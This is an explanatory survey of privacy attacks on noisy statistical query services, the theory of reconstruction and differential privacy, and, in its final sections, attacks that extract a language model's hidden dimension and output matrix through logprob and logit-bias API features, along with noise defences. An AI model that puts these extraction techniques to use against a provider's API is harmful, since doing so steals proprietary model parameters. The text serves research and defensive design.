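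The weakness is in the dynamic noise. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who knows several facts that together match only one person in the database, and who wants to learn a yes-or-no secret about that person. The attacker asks two questions whose groups are identical if the secret is "yes" and differ only by that person if it is "no". Most of the conditions appear in both questions, so their static errors cancel when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. The dynamic errors of these conditions cancel only if the groups are identical. With five known facts, the difference between the answers behaves as follows.

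| Secret | Groups | Average difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Identical | 0 | 2 |
| No | Differ by one person | 1 | 12 |

The attacker can tell the two cases apart because their variances differ by a factor of six. The averages differ by only one, which the noise would hide well enough if the variances were equal. A difference of 6 is more than four standard deviations from the average in the first case and about one and a half in the second, so it is strong evidence for "no". Each further condition adds noise only to the second case, so questions with more noise reveal more. The attacker can also build several such pairs from the same facts and combine the results.

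Gadotti and colleagues tested this on their own implementation of the published design. On a synthetic dataset in which every record met the attack's assumptions, the attack used five known facts to find the secret with an accuracy of 89.4% according to the paper's abstract, or 92.6% according to its body. It did much worse on four more realistic datasets, at 64% to 69%. People with a unique combination of facts tend to belong to small groups, and Diffix suppressed many of the answers that the attack needed.

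Their second attack got around most of this by adding dummy conditions that change the noise but exclude nobody, such as "age is not 15" in a database of adults. If the two groups in a pair are identical, the extra noise cancels and the difference stays almost the same whichever dummy condition the attacker uses. Otherwise the difference fluctuates, so the attacker only has to check how much it varies. On the four realistic datasets, the attack correctly inferred the secret for between 87% and 97% of all the people tested.

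The attacker in these tests already knew a lot about each person: 10 facts in the Adult data and 40 in another census dataset. But in a set of credit card applications, six facts were enough to infer the secret correctly for 93% of people.

The full attack took a median of 304 questions per person on the Adult data, most of them used to find a usable combination of facts. A shorter version chose one combination by a simple rule and skipped the person if that combination failed. It targeted 55.4% of people and was right for 91.7% of them, or roughly half of everyone, with at most 32 questions each. An attacker would need only one account, even under a fairly strict limit on questions. A cap below 32 questions would make Diffix nearly useless to the analysts it was built for.

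### Aircloak's reply and the later versions

Gadotti and colleagues sent Aircloak their first attack before publishing it. They report that Aircloak acknowledged the attack in a blog post but called it impractical because real datasets rarely met its assumptions. Gadotti and colleagues then developed the dummy-condition attack, which considerably weakens this objection because it needs weaker assumptions and includes a check of whether they hold.

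Two more attacks on Diffix followed in October 2018. One trained a classifier to tell whether a person was in a location dataset. It correctly identified 50 of the 62 people who were in it, but needed about 32,000 questions per person. The other was a reconstruction attack, and Aircloak responded by restricting the SQL functions the attack relied on.

*QueryCheetah* (Stevanoski, Cretu and de Montjoye, 2024) describes how Diffix changed over the following versions. Its developers ran two bounty programmes that paid experts to attack it, and they added defences as the attacks came in. Four of these apply to ordinary counts. Diffix refused conditions that exclude or list particular values in columns where at least 80% of the values each identified one person. In other columns, it allowed such conditions only for values that were among the 200 most common and shared by at least ten people. It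 also added noise to the answers to questions with no conditions, which previously had no noise, and changed how it derived the dynamic noise from the people selected.

A later version, Diffix-Elm, forbids conditions of this kind altogether. All known attacks that infer a personal attribute from Diffix depend on such conditions. Stevanoski and colleagues say the change drastically reduces what the system can do as a general tool.

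### Automated audits

Experts had found all these attacks by studying the systems closely, which can take months. Creţu and colleagues built QuerySnout to see whether a program could find such attacks by itself. It starts with random sets of 100 questions. It runs each set on many simulated databases with known secret values, and trains a simple classifier to predict the secret from the noisy answers. It then keeps the most successful sets, changes them slightly and repeats the process.

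QuerySnout matched or beat the attacks it was compared with. Against a copy of Diffix it reached 78% to 80% accuracy on three datasets, while the first attack by Gadotti and colleagues reached 73% to 77%. Against the copy of TableBuilder it reached about 85% on all three, including the insurance data on which the equal-answers attack had done little better than guessing. When it was given all the records, with only the target's secret missing, it reached 88% to 92% against Diffix and 97% to 99% against TableBuilder. Few real attackers know that much, but in this worst case the noise provided little protection.

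Limiting the number of questions reduced QuerySnout's accuracy only slowly. With 10 questions, it was still right 69.3% of the time against Diffix on the Adult data.

The program mostly rediscovered a known weakness, since pairs of questions that differ by one person accounted for at least 97% of its accuracy against both systems. It did not use dummy conditions, so its results against Diffix are lower than those of the best manual attack and probably understate the risk.

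Stevanoski and colleagues built a faster program and used it to test Diffix's four added defences. They first used it to find attacks on a version without the defences, then switched the defences on. Next they repeated the search with the defences on, to look for ways around them. The table shows the accuracy when the program's queries could also include ranges and lists of values.

| Dataset | No added defences | Defences added after the search | Defences in place during the search |
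|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.9% | 72.2% | 75.8% |
| Census | 81.6% | 73.0% | 75.9% |
| Insurance | 85.4% | 82.5% | 84.1% |

Testing the defences only against the attacks already found would have overstated their effectiveness. On the two census datasets, the new search recovered about a third to two-fifths of the accuracy lost to the defences. On the insurance data, an attacker who ran the new search lost little more than one percentage point of accuracy to the defences.

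These averages also hide large differences between people. When the program attacked every unique record in the Adult data, without the added defences, its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points between records, so an audit of a few randomly chosen people could easily miss those at greatest risk.

### Which fixes address the cause

Both systems let a user ask many different questions whose answers depend on the same value, while the noise in each answer stays about the same size. Both derive the noise from the set of people selected, so comparing answers can reveal whether two sets are the same. A fix addresses the cause if it changes either property.

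Most of Diffix's changes before Elm restricted certain functions and conditions. These restrictions removed the questions that particular attacks had used, but left many others that could be used in the same way, and the automated search found some of them. Dummy conditions are also hard to filter out. Diffix would have to evaluate each question with and without every condition, and removing a condition because it excludes nobody would reveal something about the data.

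Similarly, the Bureau may not be able to identify attackers by monitoring TableBuilder's logs, as it plans to, because an analyst comparing the numbers of men and women across occupations runs much the same queries as someone measuring the noise. Giving guests coarser data is a better protection, because even an exact count reveals less about a person when the categories are broad.

A cap on queries addresses the cause if it is low enough and, like the limit that Dobkin and colleagues proved, covers everyone who might pool their answers. Asghar and Kaafar found that with errors of at most 2, even 100 questions per value removed the noise from most counts. Repeatable noise does not make a separate cap for each user safer, because users who pool their answers can each ask different questions.

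Another option is to add noise once to a table of the smallest possible categories and compute every answer from that table. Every way of splitting a group then gives the same noisy total, so averaging the totals doesn't remove the noise. The noise also need not depend on who is in each category, which removes the leak that affected Diffix. However, errors build up when a group contains many categories. If each small category has an error between −2 and 2, a total over 5,000 of them is typically off by about 100, whereas TableBuilder's own total is never off by more than 2. Asghar and Kaafar note that more careful methods of keeping tables consistent can do much better than simple addition.

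Diffix-Elm addresses the cause by removing a class of questions, which is a serious loss for analysts. Asghar and Kaafar prefer to add more noise the more questions a user is allowed to ask. They consider fresh noise safe if it is scaled this way, and would use repeatable noise mainly to avoid drawing new noise when a question is repeated exactly.

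## How much noise any defence needs

Asghar and Kaafar's advice to add more noise as users ask more questions has a mathematical basis that applies to every system. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that any service answering too many questions too accurately reveals almost its whole database, however it produces the noise. They proved this with a reconstruction attack, which solves for many hidden records at once from many approximate answers.

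In their model of a database, each of n people has one secret bit, 1 or 0, such as whether they have asthma. A user asks about a group of people, and the true answer is the number of 1s in that group. The service adds an error to each answer.

### Unlimited questions

If no error is larger than E and the attacker can ask about every possible group, the attacker can find all but 4E of the bits. Dwork gives a short proof of this.

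The attacker considers every possible database and discards any whose count for some group is more than E away from the service's answer. The true database is never discarded, so at least one remains. The people whose true bit is 0 have a true count of 0, so the service's answer for that group is at most E, and the count in any remaining database is at most 2E. That database therefore gives a wrong 1 to at most 2E people. By the same argument for the people whose true bit is 1, it gives a wrong 0 to at most 2E people. The attacker doesn't need to know who belongs to either group, because they have asked about every group.

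For the company with 300 employees and errors of at most 3, this attack would find the correct bit for at least 288 people. It would take 2³⁰⁰ questions, a number with 91 digits, so nobody could carry it out. But it shows that a service with no limit on questions needs noise in proportion to the size of its database, because errors of up to n/401 still let the attacker find 99% of the bits.

### A feasible number of questions

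Dinur and Nissim's main result is that an attacker with limited time can reconstruct nearly all the bits from the answers to roughly n(log n)² questions about random groups, if the errors are well below √n.

To see why, suppose a candidate database is wrong about d people. A random group includes each of them with probability 1/2, so the candidate's count for the group typically differs from the true count by at least about √d/2. In a database of a million people, a candidate wrong about 1% of them is typically off by 50 or more. If the errors in the answers are much smaller than that, each random question has a good chance of ruling the candidate out. After enough questions, the attacker has almost certainly ruled out every candidate with many mistakes.

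Checking the candidates one by one would take far too long, so the attacker lets each bit be any number between 0 and 1 and uses linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear constraints. The attacker then rounds the results to get the reconstructed database.

The attack never repeats a question, and the proof does not depend on where the errors come from, so repeatable noise is no safer against this attack than fresh noise with equally small errors. Publishing a noisy table once and then closing the database doesn't help either if the table gives accurate enough answers to all these questions, because an attacker could run the reconstruction on the table.

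If the n people are a random sample from a much larger population, chance alone makes a count vary by roughly √n. Statisticians would like the noise added for privacy to be smaller than that, but Dinur and Nissim's result rules this out for a service that answers so many arbitrary questions. Dwork notes that noise below √n can still protect people if the number of questions is well below n. A strict cap on everyone's combined questions can therefore work.

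### Faster attacks and less reliable answers

Dwork and Yekhanin, in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, reduced the number of questions to n, all chosen in advance. One question covers everybody. Each of the others covers half the database, and any two of these halves share exactly a quarter of the database. Because of this pattern, the attacker can calculate each bit by adding some of the answers, subtracting others and dividing by roughly n.

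This is averaging applied to different questions. The n errors of size E partly cancel, so their sum is about E√n, and dividing by n leaves an error of about E/√n in each bit. Rounding then gives the right bit unless E is comparable to √n or larger.

The service can't prevent this by choosing its errors cleverly. Dwork and Yekhanin's proof implies that if no error is larger than E, at most 36E² bits come out wrong, whatever the pattern of errors. With about a million people and errors of up to 10, the attacker gets at most 3,600 people wrong and more than 99.6% right. The calculation takes about n log n steps for n people, or about 20 million steps for a million people. The original attack took about n⁵(log n)⁴ steps in the worst case, which is more than 10³⁰ for the same number of people.

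Another defence is to make some answers wildly wrong and keep the rest accurate. Dwork, Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar showed in 2007 that reconstruction still works if just under 24% of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. Dwork and Yekhanin's other attack, which finds one chosen bit at a time, tolerates just under half. No attack can do better in general, because a service could answer half the questions from the real database and half from a copy with every bit reversed, and nobody could then tell a database of all 0s from one of all 1s.

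However, this attack needs questions that give people different weights, and while some answers can be inaccurate, the rest must be very close to the truth. If a published table answers three-quarters of all such questions to within 1 of the truth, the attack uses 330 questions with weights of up to 330 and finds the chosen bit with a probability of at least 3/4. Repeating the attack raises the probability. The number of questions does not depend on the size of the database, but few real services are likely to be that accurate on sums with such large weights.

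### A reconstruction in practice

The proofs guarantee little for small databases. For the company with 300 employees and errors of up to 3, Dwork and Yekhanin's bound allows 324 wrong bits, which is more than the number of employees. Cohen and Nissim's *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) showed that reconstruction can still work very well at this scale.

They attacked Diffix during the first of its bounty programmes, from December 2017 to May 2018. They knew the client numbers in a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank and wanted to find out which loans had a particular status. They asked 3,500 questions about each of four ranges of client numbers, which contained 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans. The errors in the answers had a standard deviation of 4. The attack recovered the status of every loan in all four ranges.

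The main difficulty was asking about random groups. Describing a random group normally takes many conditions, and Diffix adds more noise for each one. Cohen and Nissim got around this with short conditions that used arithmetic on the client numbers to select groups that were random enough.

They also simulated the attack to see how much noise would stop it. For 100 people and 2,550 questions, average accuracy fell below 99% when the standard deviation of the noise reached 5, and below 95% when it reached 7. With the standard deviation fixed at 4, accuracy passed 95% at 1,150 questions and 99% at 2,050. Each calculation took less than four seconds on a laptop.

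The size of the database, n, made little difference. This makes sense because a random question includes each person with probability 1/2, so every question provides some information about everybody. When the number of questions, m, is much larger than n, the error in each person's estimated bit is roughly 2σ/√m, which does not depend on n. For σ = 4 and 2,050 questions, the error is about 0.18, so rounding is right about 99% of the time.

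An attacker may not need to know the client numbers. In another simulation, Cohen and Nissim tried to find out which of 100 possible client numbers were in the database. They found 11 of the 12 that were, with no false positives.

Dinur and Nissim's attack assumes that users can specify which people an answer covers, and the later version of Diffix described in *Diffix Elm* (2022) no longer lets them. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) cautions more generally that the theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed, because several databases, or a very large number, may fit the same statistics. This ambiguity gives real protection when an agency publishes a few tables, but only weak protection when users can choose thousands of questions.

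### Differential privacy

Reconstruction attacks show how much noise is too little. Differential privacy is a way to calculate how much is enough, whatever the attacker already knows. It compares any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record. A randomised system K is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

Adding or removing one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The maximum factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1 and 3 at ε = ln 3 (about 1.1). Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question and tends to think of values from 0.01 to ln 3.

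The noise between −3 and 3 in the earlier examples does not satisfy this definition for any ε. The system can answer 27 if the true count is 24, but never if it is 23. A single answer can therefore rule out one of the two counts, which the definition forbids.

Laplace noise avoids this because it has no maximum. The probability density of an error z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|), so it falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from zero. One person changes a count by at most 1, which shifts the distribution of answers by the same amount. The probability of any answer therefore changes by at most a factor of e^ε, as the definition requires.

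This noise has a scale of 1/ε and a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 for ε = 0.1 and 1.3 for ε = ln 3. It does not depend on the size of the database. An error of 14 makes a count of 24 employees with asthma useless but is negligible in a count of 80,000 patients.

For other questions, the scale is Δ/ε, where Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the answer. For a total salary, Δ is the highest salary anyone could have. A table that puts each person in exactly one category has a sensitivity of 1, because adding or removing someone changes one cell by 1. A service can therefore release the whole table by adding to each cell the noise that a single count needs. This is one reason to add noise once to a table of small categories and answer every question from that table.

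Nothing the attacker calculates from the answers can weaken the guarantee. If the answers have nearly the same distribution whether or not a person's data is included, so does anything calculated from them, including an average, a difference or a reconstruction.

### How the loss adds up

Each new answer weakens the guarantee. If two answers have independent noise and each can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε, together they can change them by e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε), so the values of ε add up. This holds whether the questions are the same or different, even if the attacker chooses each one after seeing the previous answers.

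A service that wants a total loss of at most ε must therefore divide that privacy budget among its answers. Suppose it plans to answer the same count k times. Each answer gets a budget of ε/k, so its noise has a scale of k/ε and a standard deviation of √2 × k/ε. Averaging k independent answers divides the standard deviation by √k, which leaves

√2 × k/(ε√k) = √(2k)/ε

The average gets worse as k increases. With a total budget of ε = 1:

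| Number of answers | Standard deviation of each answer | Standard deviation of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 4.5 |
| 62 | 87.7 | 11.1 |

Under the fixed noise in the earlier example, 62 answers were enough to find the exact count, but here they give a much less accurate result than asking once. Wang, Li and colleagues use the same calculation in *Multi-tier Differential Private Query Release* (2026) to show why splitting a budget is wasteful.

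If the number of questions isn't known in advance, the service can use half of its remaining budget on each new answer. The budget then never runs out, but the noise scale doubles with each new answer, reaching 1,024/ε at the tenth. Returning a stored answer to a repeated question uses no extra budget.

Other kinds of noise make better use of a budget. A common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ, such as one in a million, to the probability on the right-hand side of the definition. This lets a service use Gaussian (normally distributed) noise, whose standard deviation needs to grow only in proportion to about √k for k answers. The mean of k answers to the same question is then about as accurate as a single answer would have been. Noise of about √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, is also enough to protect n different answers, so Dinur and Nissim's lower limit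 is close to what is needed.

A large budget may still prevent reconstruction, even if it gives little protection in the strict sense. *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026) studies records of d numbers, using a related measure of privacy loss called ρ. Reconstruction is impossible when ρ is far below d, and the paper gives an attack that succeeds when ρ is far above d. If the attacker knows that the records vary in only s independent ways, the threshold falls to s. Extra detail therefore makes a record harder to reconstruct in full only to the extent that it can't be predicted from the rest of the record.

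### Budgets for each account

Suppose a service gives each account its own privacy budget ε and adds independent noise to every answer. If m accounts pool their answers, the privacy guarantee against the group can weaken from ε to mε. At ε = 0.1, the answers given to one account can change the odds about a person's record by a factor of at most 1.11, while for 50 accounts the limit is e⁵, or about 148. If each account spends its whole budget on the same count, 3,074 accounts can average their answers and find the exact number with 95% probability.

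Side information can make this worse. *Cookie Monster* (2024), a paper on privacy budgets for measuring online advertising, proves that colluding parties' budgets add up there too. In some cases each budget counts twice, because the parties write their questions using public data they hold about the same people.

The loss can grow more slowly with Gaussian noise. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) studies services that search a customer's documents and give the most relevant ones to a language model. In the analysis, the service adds Gaussian noise to the relevance scores and gives each account its own budget. Burnat treats k colluding accounts as one account that asks k times as many questions, and finds that the loss grows roughly in proportion to √k. If each account had a budget of 1, the combined loss would be about 3.16 for ten accounts and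 7.07 for fifty.

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Burnat's bound also has a smaller term proportional to k, which raises the totals to about 3.9 and 10.7. The result covers only the search step, not the text the model then writes, and it applies to accounts that can search the same documents, such as those of colleagues in one company. An outsider whose searches never reach those documents learns nothing about them, however many accounts they have.

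### Sharing noise between accounts

*DProvDB* (Zhang and He, 2023) reuses noise across analysts instead of drawing it independently for each. The paper points out that the joint loss of colluding analysts must be at least the largest of their individual budgets and need not exceed the sum. Reusing noise achieves the lower figure. Suppose Alice has a budget of 0.5 and Bob has 0.3. The system makes one noisy table with a budget of 0.5 and answers Alice from it, then adds more noise to that table for Bob. If the two collude, Bob's version of the table adds no information to Alice's, so their joint loss is 0.5 rather than 0.8.

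Wang and colleagues extend this method to a type of noise better suited to whole-number counts. They also prove that the method can't work for discrete Gaussian noise, a widely used alternative. *Private Lossless Multiple Release* (2025) notes that any differentially private system can make several releases in this way if it accepts a total loss higher by a constant factor.

In all these designs, people with equal budgets who ask the same question can receive the same noisy answer, so extra accounts don't help them average out the noise. But the protection covers only the table or question for which the system shares the noise. If Bob later needs an answer with a budget of 0.7, DProvDB has to use another 0.2 for new noise and combine the results, which raises the joint loss to 0.7. Questions that need different tables also use up more of the total budget.

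Sharing noise requires the parts of a service to communicate. In *The Privacy of the Analyst and The Power of the State*, Dwork, Naor and Vadhan (2012) proved that servers holding the same database cannot give useful answers to more than about n² counting questions in total while maintaining differential privacy if they don't share what users have asked. Coordinated systems can answer exponentially many because they can base new answers on earlier ones. A provider that handles every account separately can therefore answer far fewer questions privately than one that coordinates across accounts.

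A drawback of coordination is that the answers one person receives may reveal what others have asked. Dwork and colleagues designed a system that hides other users' questions but is considerably less accurate. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the error as a fraction of a database of n people rises from 1/√n to 1/n^(1/4), or from 0.1% to about 3% for a million people. *Differential Privacy for the Analyst via Private Equilibrium Computation* (Hsu, Roth and Ullman, 2012) describes a system that protects each analyst's questions even if the other analysts collude or register several accounts. In some settings, its error is nearly as low as that of systems without this protection.

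### When one party uses up the shared budget

A single budget for all accounts restores the original guarantee, because it limits the total loss no matter who asks. But anyone can then use up the budget for everyone else. Zhang and He give the example of an outside researcher who asks first and leaves nothing for the company's own analysts. Their system limits both the total and each analyst's share, which depends on how much the administrator trusts them. This works if the administrator knows who the analysts are, but someone who can register repeatedly gets a new limit each time and can still exhaust the total.

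*Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in the Attribution API, a proposed web standard for measuring whether advertisements lead to purchases. Each user's browser keeps a privacy budget for every website that requests measurements, and a total budget for all of them. Anyone can register more websites. In one of the paper's examples, the limits are 0.5 for each website and 4 in total, so someone who controls eight websites could use up a user's total budget after a single visit. Honest advertisers would then get empty reports about that user until the budget was renewed.

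Simple limits on requests don't solve this well, because many honest requests use no budget. Big Bird instead limits how much of the budget each site can use, both when it shows advertisements and when it records purchases. It also limits how many new sites can become involved after one user action, such as a click. Tholoniat and colleagues suggest that two or three would be enough for normal browsing. Adding websites then achieves little for an attacker without many real actions by real users. The draft standard has adopted the design.

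In advertising, honest use requires a person to visit one site and later another, and this solution relies on that. A service that only answers questions has no equivalent requirement, because an attacker's request can look exactly like a customer's.

Tholoniat and colleagues also found that individual budgets can fail without any collusion. Suppose many advertisers make a rough measurement and ask a further question only if the result is high. The total budget is then more likely to run out when the true value is high, so a newcomer whose first request is refused learns something about that value without using any budget. A similar leak can occur when the answers given to one party affect the data that others later measure, for example by influencing which advertisements people see. In both cases, the privacy loss to one party can exceed that party's budget by an amount that grows with the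 number of parties. A total budget still gives a valid guarantee because it covers what all the parties learn together. Tholoniat and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the total budget for privacy and using individual budgets only to divide it among the parties.

### What differential privacy does not hide

Differential privacy limits what people can learn from the presence of one record, but not what they can learn from the database as a whole. Dwork gives the example of someone who knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. That person can work out Turing's height from a database that gives the average height of Lithuanian women, although he isn't in it. Including his record would make almost no difference, so differential privacy allows this.

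Facts about large groups also remain visible. For a group of g people, the guaranteed limit loosens from a factor of e^ε to e^(gε). At ε = 0.1, the limit for a group of 50 is a factor of 148, the same as for 50 colluding accounts. This is deliberate, because a database that hid every fact about large groups would be useless for statistics.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. A developer can train a model with differential privacy to limit what its outputs reveal about any one training record. But the model's hidden dimension is usually a design choice that does not depend on any particular record, so the developer could publish it exactly with zero privacy loss. Differential privacy also does not stop anyone from copying a useful model's general behaviour, since that should hardly depend on any single record.

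A provider could apply the definition to the model itself by requiring that any two possible models give nearly the same distribution of answers. This would hide the model's behaviour, but customers would get almost the same answers from a good model as from a bad one.

Protecting one number is more realistic. A provider can hide differences of up to Δ in a particular score over k answers by adding Laplace noise of scale kΔ/ε to each answer. This protects the score from averaging, provided k counts the answers given to all accounts and no other output reveals the score.

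## Noise on a language model's token probabilities

A provider can protect a single logprob like any other number, by adding noise to it and limiting how many answers people can collect. A model's hidden dimension, however, shows up only as a pattern across thousands of answers to different prompts, so an attacker can learn more about it without repeating a question.

### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

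At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a list of h numbers called the hidden vector, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this vector by a matrix W, which has h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden vector

Each logit is therefore a weighted sum of the same h numbers, and the weights don't change from prompt to prompt. Suppose a toy model has four tokens and a hidden dimension of 2. If the hidden vector is (a, b), the four logits might be a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

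| Prompt | Hidden vector | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 2, −2 |
| C | (3, 5) | 3, 5, 8, 1 |

The logits for prompt C equal those for A plus twice those for B. This model's logits for any other prompt are also a combination of those for A and B, so someone who sees only the logits can work out that the hidden dimension is 2.

Real models have the same structure on a larger scale. The smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. The first 4,096 answers are normally linearly independent, and every later answer is a linear combination of them.

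Computers round their arithmetic, so the combinations are never exact. Attackers therefore use singular value decomposition, which finds the independent directions in which a set of answers varies and measures the variation in each with a number called a singular value. The first h singular values are large and the rest are close to zero, so counting the large ones gives the hidden dimension.

Logprobs reveal the same pattern. Each logprob is the logit minus a quantity that is the same for every token in that answer, so the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between the two logits. The attacker needs only somewhat more tokens than the hidden dimension, not the whole vocabulary.

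In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues tried this on six open models whose dimensions they could check. For five of them, the result was wrong by at most 1. For the small version of GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the result was 757, and they then found that the model uses only 757 of them.

### The attack on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial API that returned complete logits. OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the five most likely tokens, and it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens to steer a model towards or away from particular words. An attacker could combine these features to reconstruct complete sets of logits. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five of its models that were available in January 2024.

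| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five dimensions were exactly right, and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the researchers also extracted the matrix W, but only up to an unknown transformation, because a different matrix gives the same logits if the hidden vectors change to match. After allowing for that, the typical error in an entry of W was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage. For comparison, a randomly initialised matrix was typically off by 0.02 in the tests on open models.

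OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, with measures like those Carlini and colleagues had proposed. One proposal was to forbid customers from using biases and logprobs in the same request, which would make the attack about ten times more expensive. The attack would still be possible, because biases alone affect which token the model picks. The best method without logprobs needed 3.7 requests per logit, compared with 0.25 for the best method with them. Removing biases would stop every method known at the time, but customers have legitimate uses for them. Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting the number of requests with biases for any one prompt, which would work only if the provider counted them across all accounts.

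The paper covers noise only briefly. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, introduces rounding errors that might have hidden the pattern in the logits. But the attack recovered the same dimension from LLaMA 7B after the same number of requests whether the weights had 16, 8 or 4 bits. This makes sense because a rounded matrix still has only h columns, so the logits still span at most h dimensions.

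In another test, they added noise to the logits of GPT-2, ada and babbage and measured the error in the extracted matrix. They concluded that enough noise would prevent the attack but could make a model less useful. The noise was the same each time a prompt was repeated, so the test did not measure how well fresh noise would withstand averaging.

A third idea was to mislead the attacker about how many dimensions the model's hidden vector has. The provider adds extra columns to W and fills the matching places in the hidden vector with random numbers small enough to have little effect on the model's predictions. Carlini and colleagues used this to make the small GPT-2 look as if it had 1,024 dimensions. The random numbers would probably have to stay the same when a query is repeated, because otherwise an attacker could shrink the false dimensions by averaging the answers.

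### An API that switched between a few fixed outputs

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same leak. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of logprobs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between index 4,600 and 4,650. Hidden dimensions are usually powers of two, so they guessed that the true dimension was 4,096 and that some of the answers were faulty. Each faulty answer can add one false dimension, so about 500 of them would explain the difference. Carlini and colleagues did not publish their own figure, so their paper neither confirms nor contradicts this guess.

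Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API could return different logprobs for the same request. They modelled this as a random choice among a few fixed outputs, which might come from copies of the model running on different hardware.

An API that switches between, say, four fixed outputs keeps returning the same four, though at first its answers seem to carry fresh noise. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the gap between the logprobs of two tokens is enough to tell which output an answer came from. An attacker can therefore sort the answers and keep a complete set from one copy of the model, without the averaging that continuous fresh noise would require.

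The cost then depends on the number of fixed outputs and hardly on how much they differ. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with four fixed outputs, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting one complete set of logprobs would take 133,000 requests instead of 25,000. Collecting enough sets to find the hidden dimension and the full pattern of the logits would cost about $2,700 instead of $500.

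Sorting works here because each copy of the model returns almost exact logits. If a provider deliberately added a large, repeatable error to each fixed output, and the errors varied from prompt to prompt, sorting the answers would not remove them. The protection would then come from these errors, and the switching would add little.

Once someone has worked out the pattern of a model's logits, they can also publish it. Anyone else can then use it to reconstruct a complete set of logprobs with about 800 requests instead of 20,000, and a limit on each account does not prevent this.

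### Noise that fails

Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed test of noise as a defence in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* Most of their experiments used Mistral-7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 4,096. They assumed the attacker could see complete logits for 10,000 different prompts.

They first ruled out some simple kinds of noise. Adding the same fixed list of errors to every answer does not help, because it can change the number of dimensions by at most one and an attacker could remove it by differencing. Multiplying the logits in each answer by a random factor of up to 11 made the model's output much worse and still did not hide the number of dimensions, because a scaled answer is still a combination of the same h directions.

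A more promising idea was to sort the noise before adding it, so that the largest error goes to the token with the largest logit, and so on. This keeps the tokens in their original order, which matters a great deal for text quality. But when Boyle and colleagues analysed the sorted noise without the logits, they still found a signal at the correct dimension, because the order of the tokens also depends on the hidden vector.

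Independent noise can hide the dimension if there is enough of it. By a theorem of Hermann Weyl, noise cannot change any singular value by more than the noise's own largest singular value. If the errors are independent and have standard deviation σ, then for N answers covering T tokens this is roughly

σ(√N + √T)

For 10,000 answers and 32,000 tokens, the largest singular value of the noise is about 279σ. The drop after the 4,096th singular value remains visible if the values before it are well above this level.

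One version of the noise added a fixed amount to a randomly chosen half of the logits. When the amount was 0.1, the drop at 4,096 was obvious. At 0.5 the curve still had a bend, and at 1 or 2 no drop was visible.

Boyle and colleagues then simulated adding fresh noise to every answer. With the largest amount of noise, 2, the defence failed when they averaged around 40 answers to each prompt. This fits the averaging formula, because averaging 40 answers divides the noise by √40, or about 6.3, which has the same effect as reducing the amount from 2 to 0.32. That lies between the levels at which a single set of answers showed a bend and a clear drop.

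An attacker who sends 10,000 prompts 40 times each collects 400,000 answers, and could split the queries among any number of accounts. A provider would need about ten times as much noise to protect against 4,000 repeats of each prompt instead of 40. That much noise would make Mistral-7B too inaccurate. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, fell from 57.78% without noise to 49.28% when the defence added 2 to half of its logits.

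### Noise keyed to the hidden state

Boyle and colleagues therefore made the noise repeatable. Their system generates it from the output of a pseudorandom function, which takes a secret key and the model's last hidden vector. Every account that sends the same prompt gets the same noise, and the noise for different prompts looks unrelated.

Part of this design comes from watermarking, which makes small changes to a model's choice of words so that its text can be recognised later. One well-known watermark derives its changes from the last few tokens. That method would not protect the hidden dimension, because prompts with the same ending would all get the same noise. Deriving the noise from the hidden vector avoids this, because the vector depends on the whole prompt.

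Repeating a prompt is now pointless, so Boyle and colleagues averaged the answers to different prompts instead. The dimension stayed hidden after they averaged 50 sets of 10,000 answers, the most they tried. They suspect this is because the logits also differ between prompts, so averaging shrinks the useful variation along with the noise. If so, averaging more sets probably wouldn't help much. But the test is not directly comparable with the one on fresh noise, in which only the noise changed.

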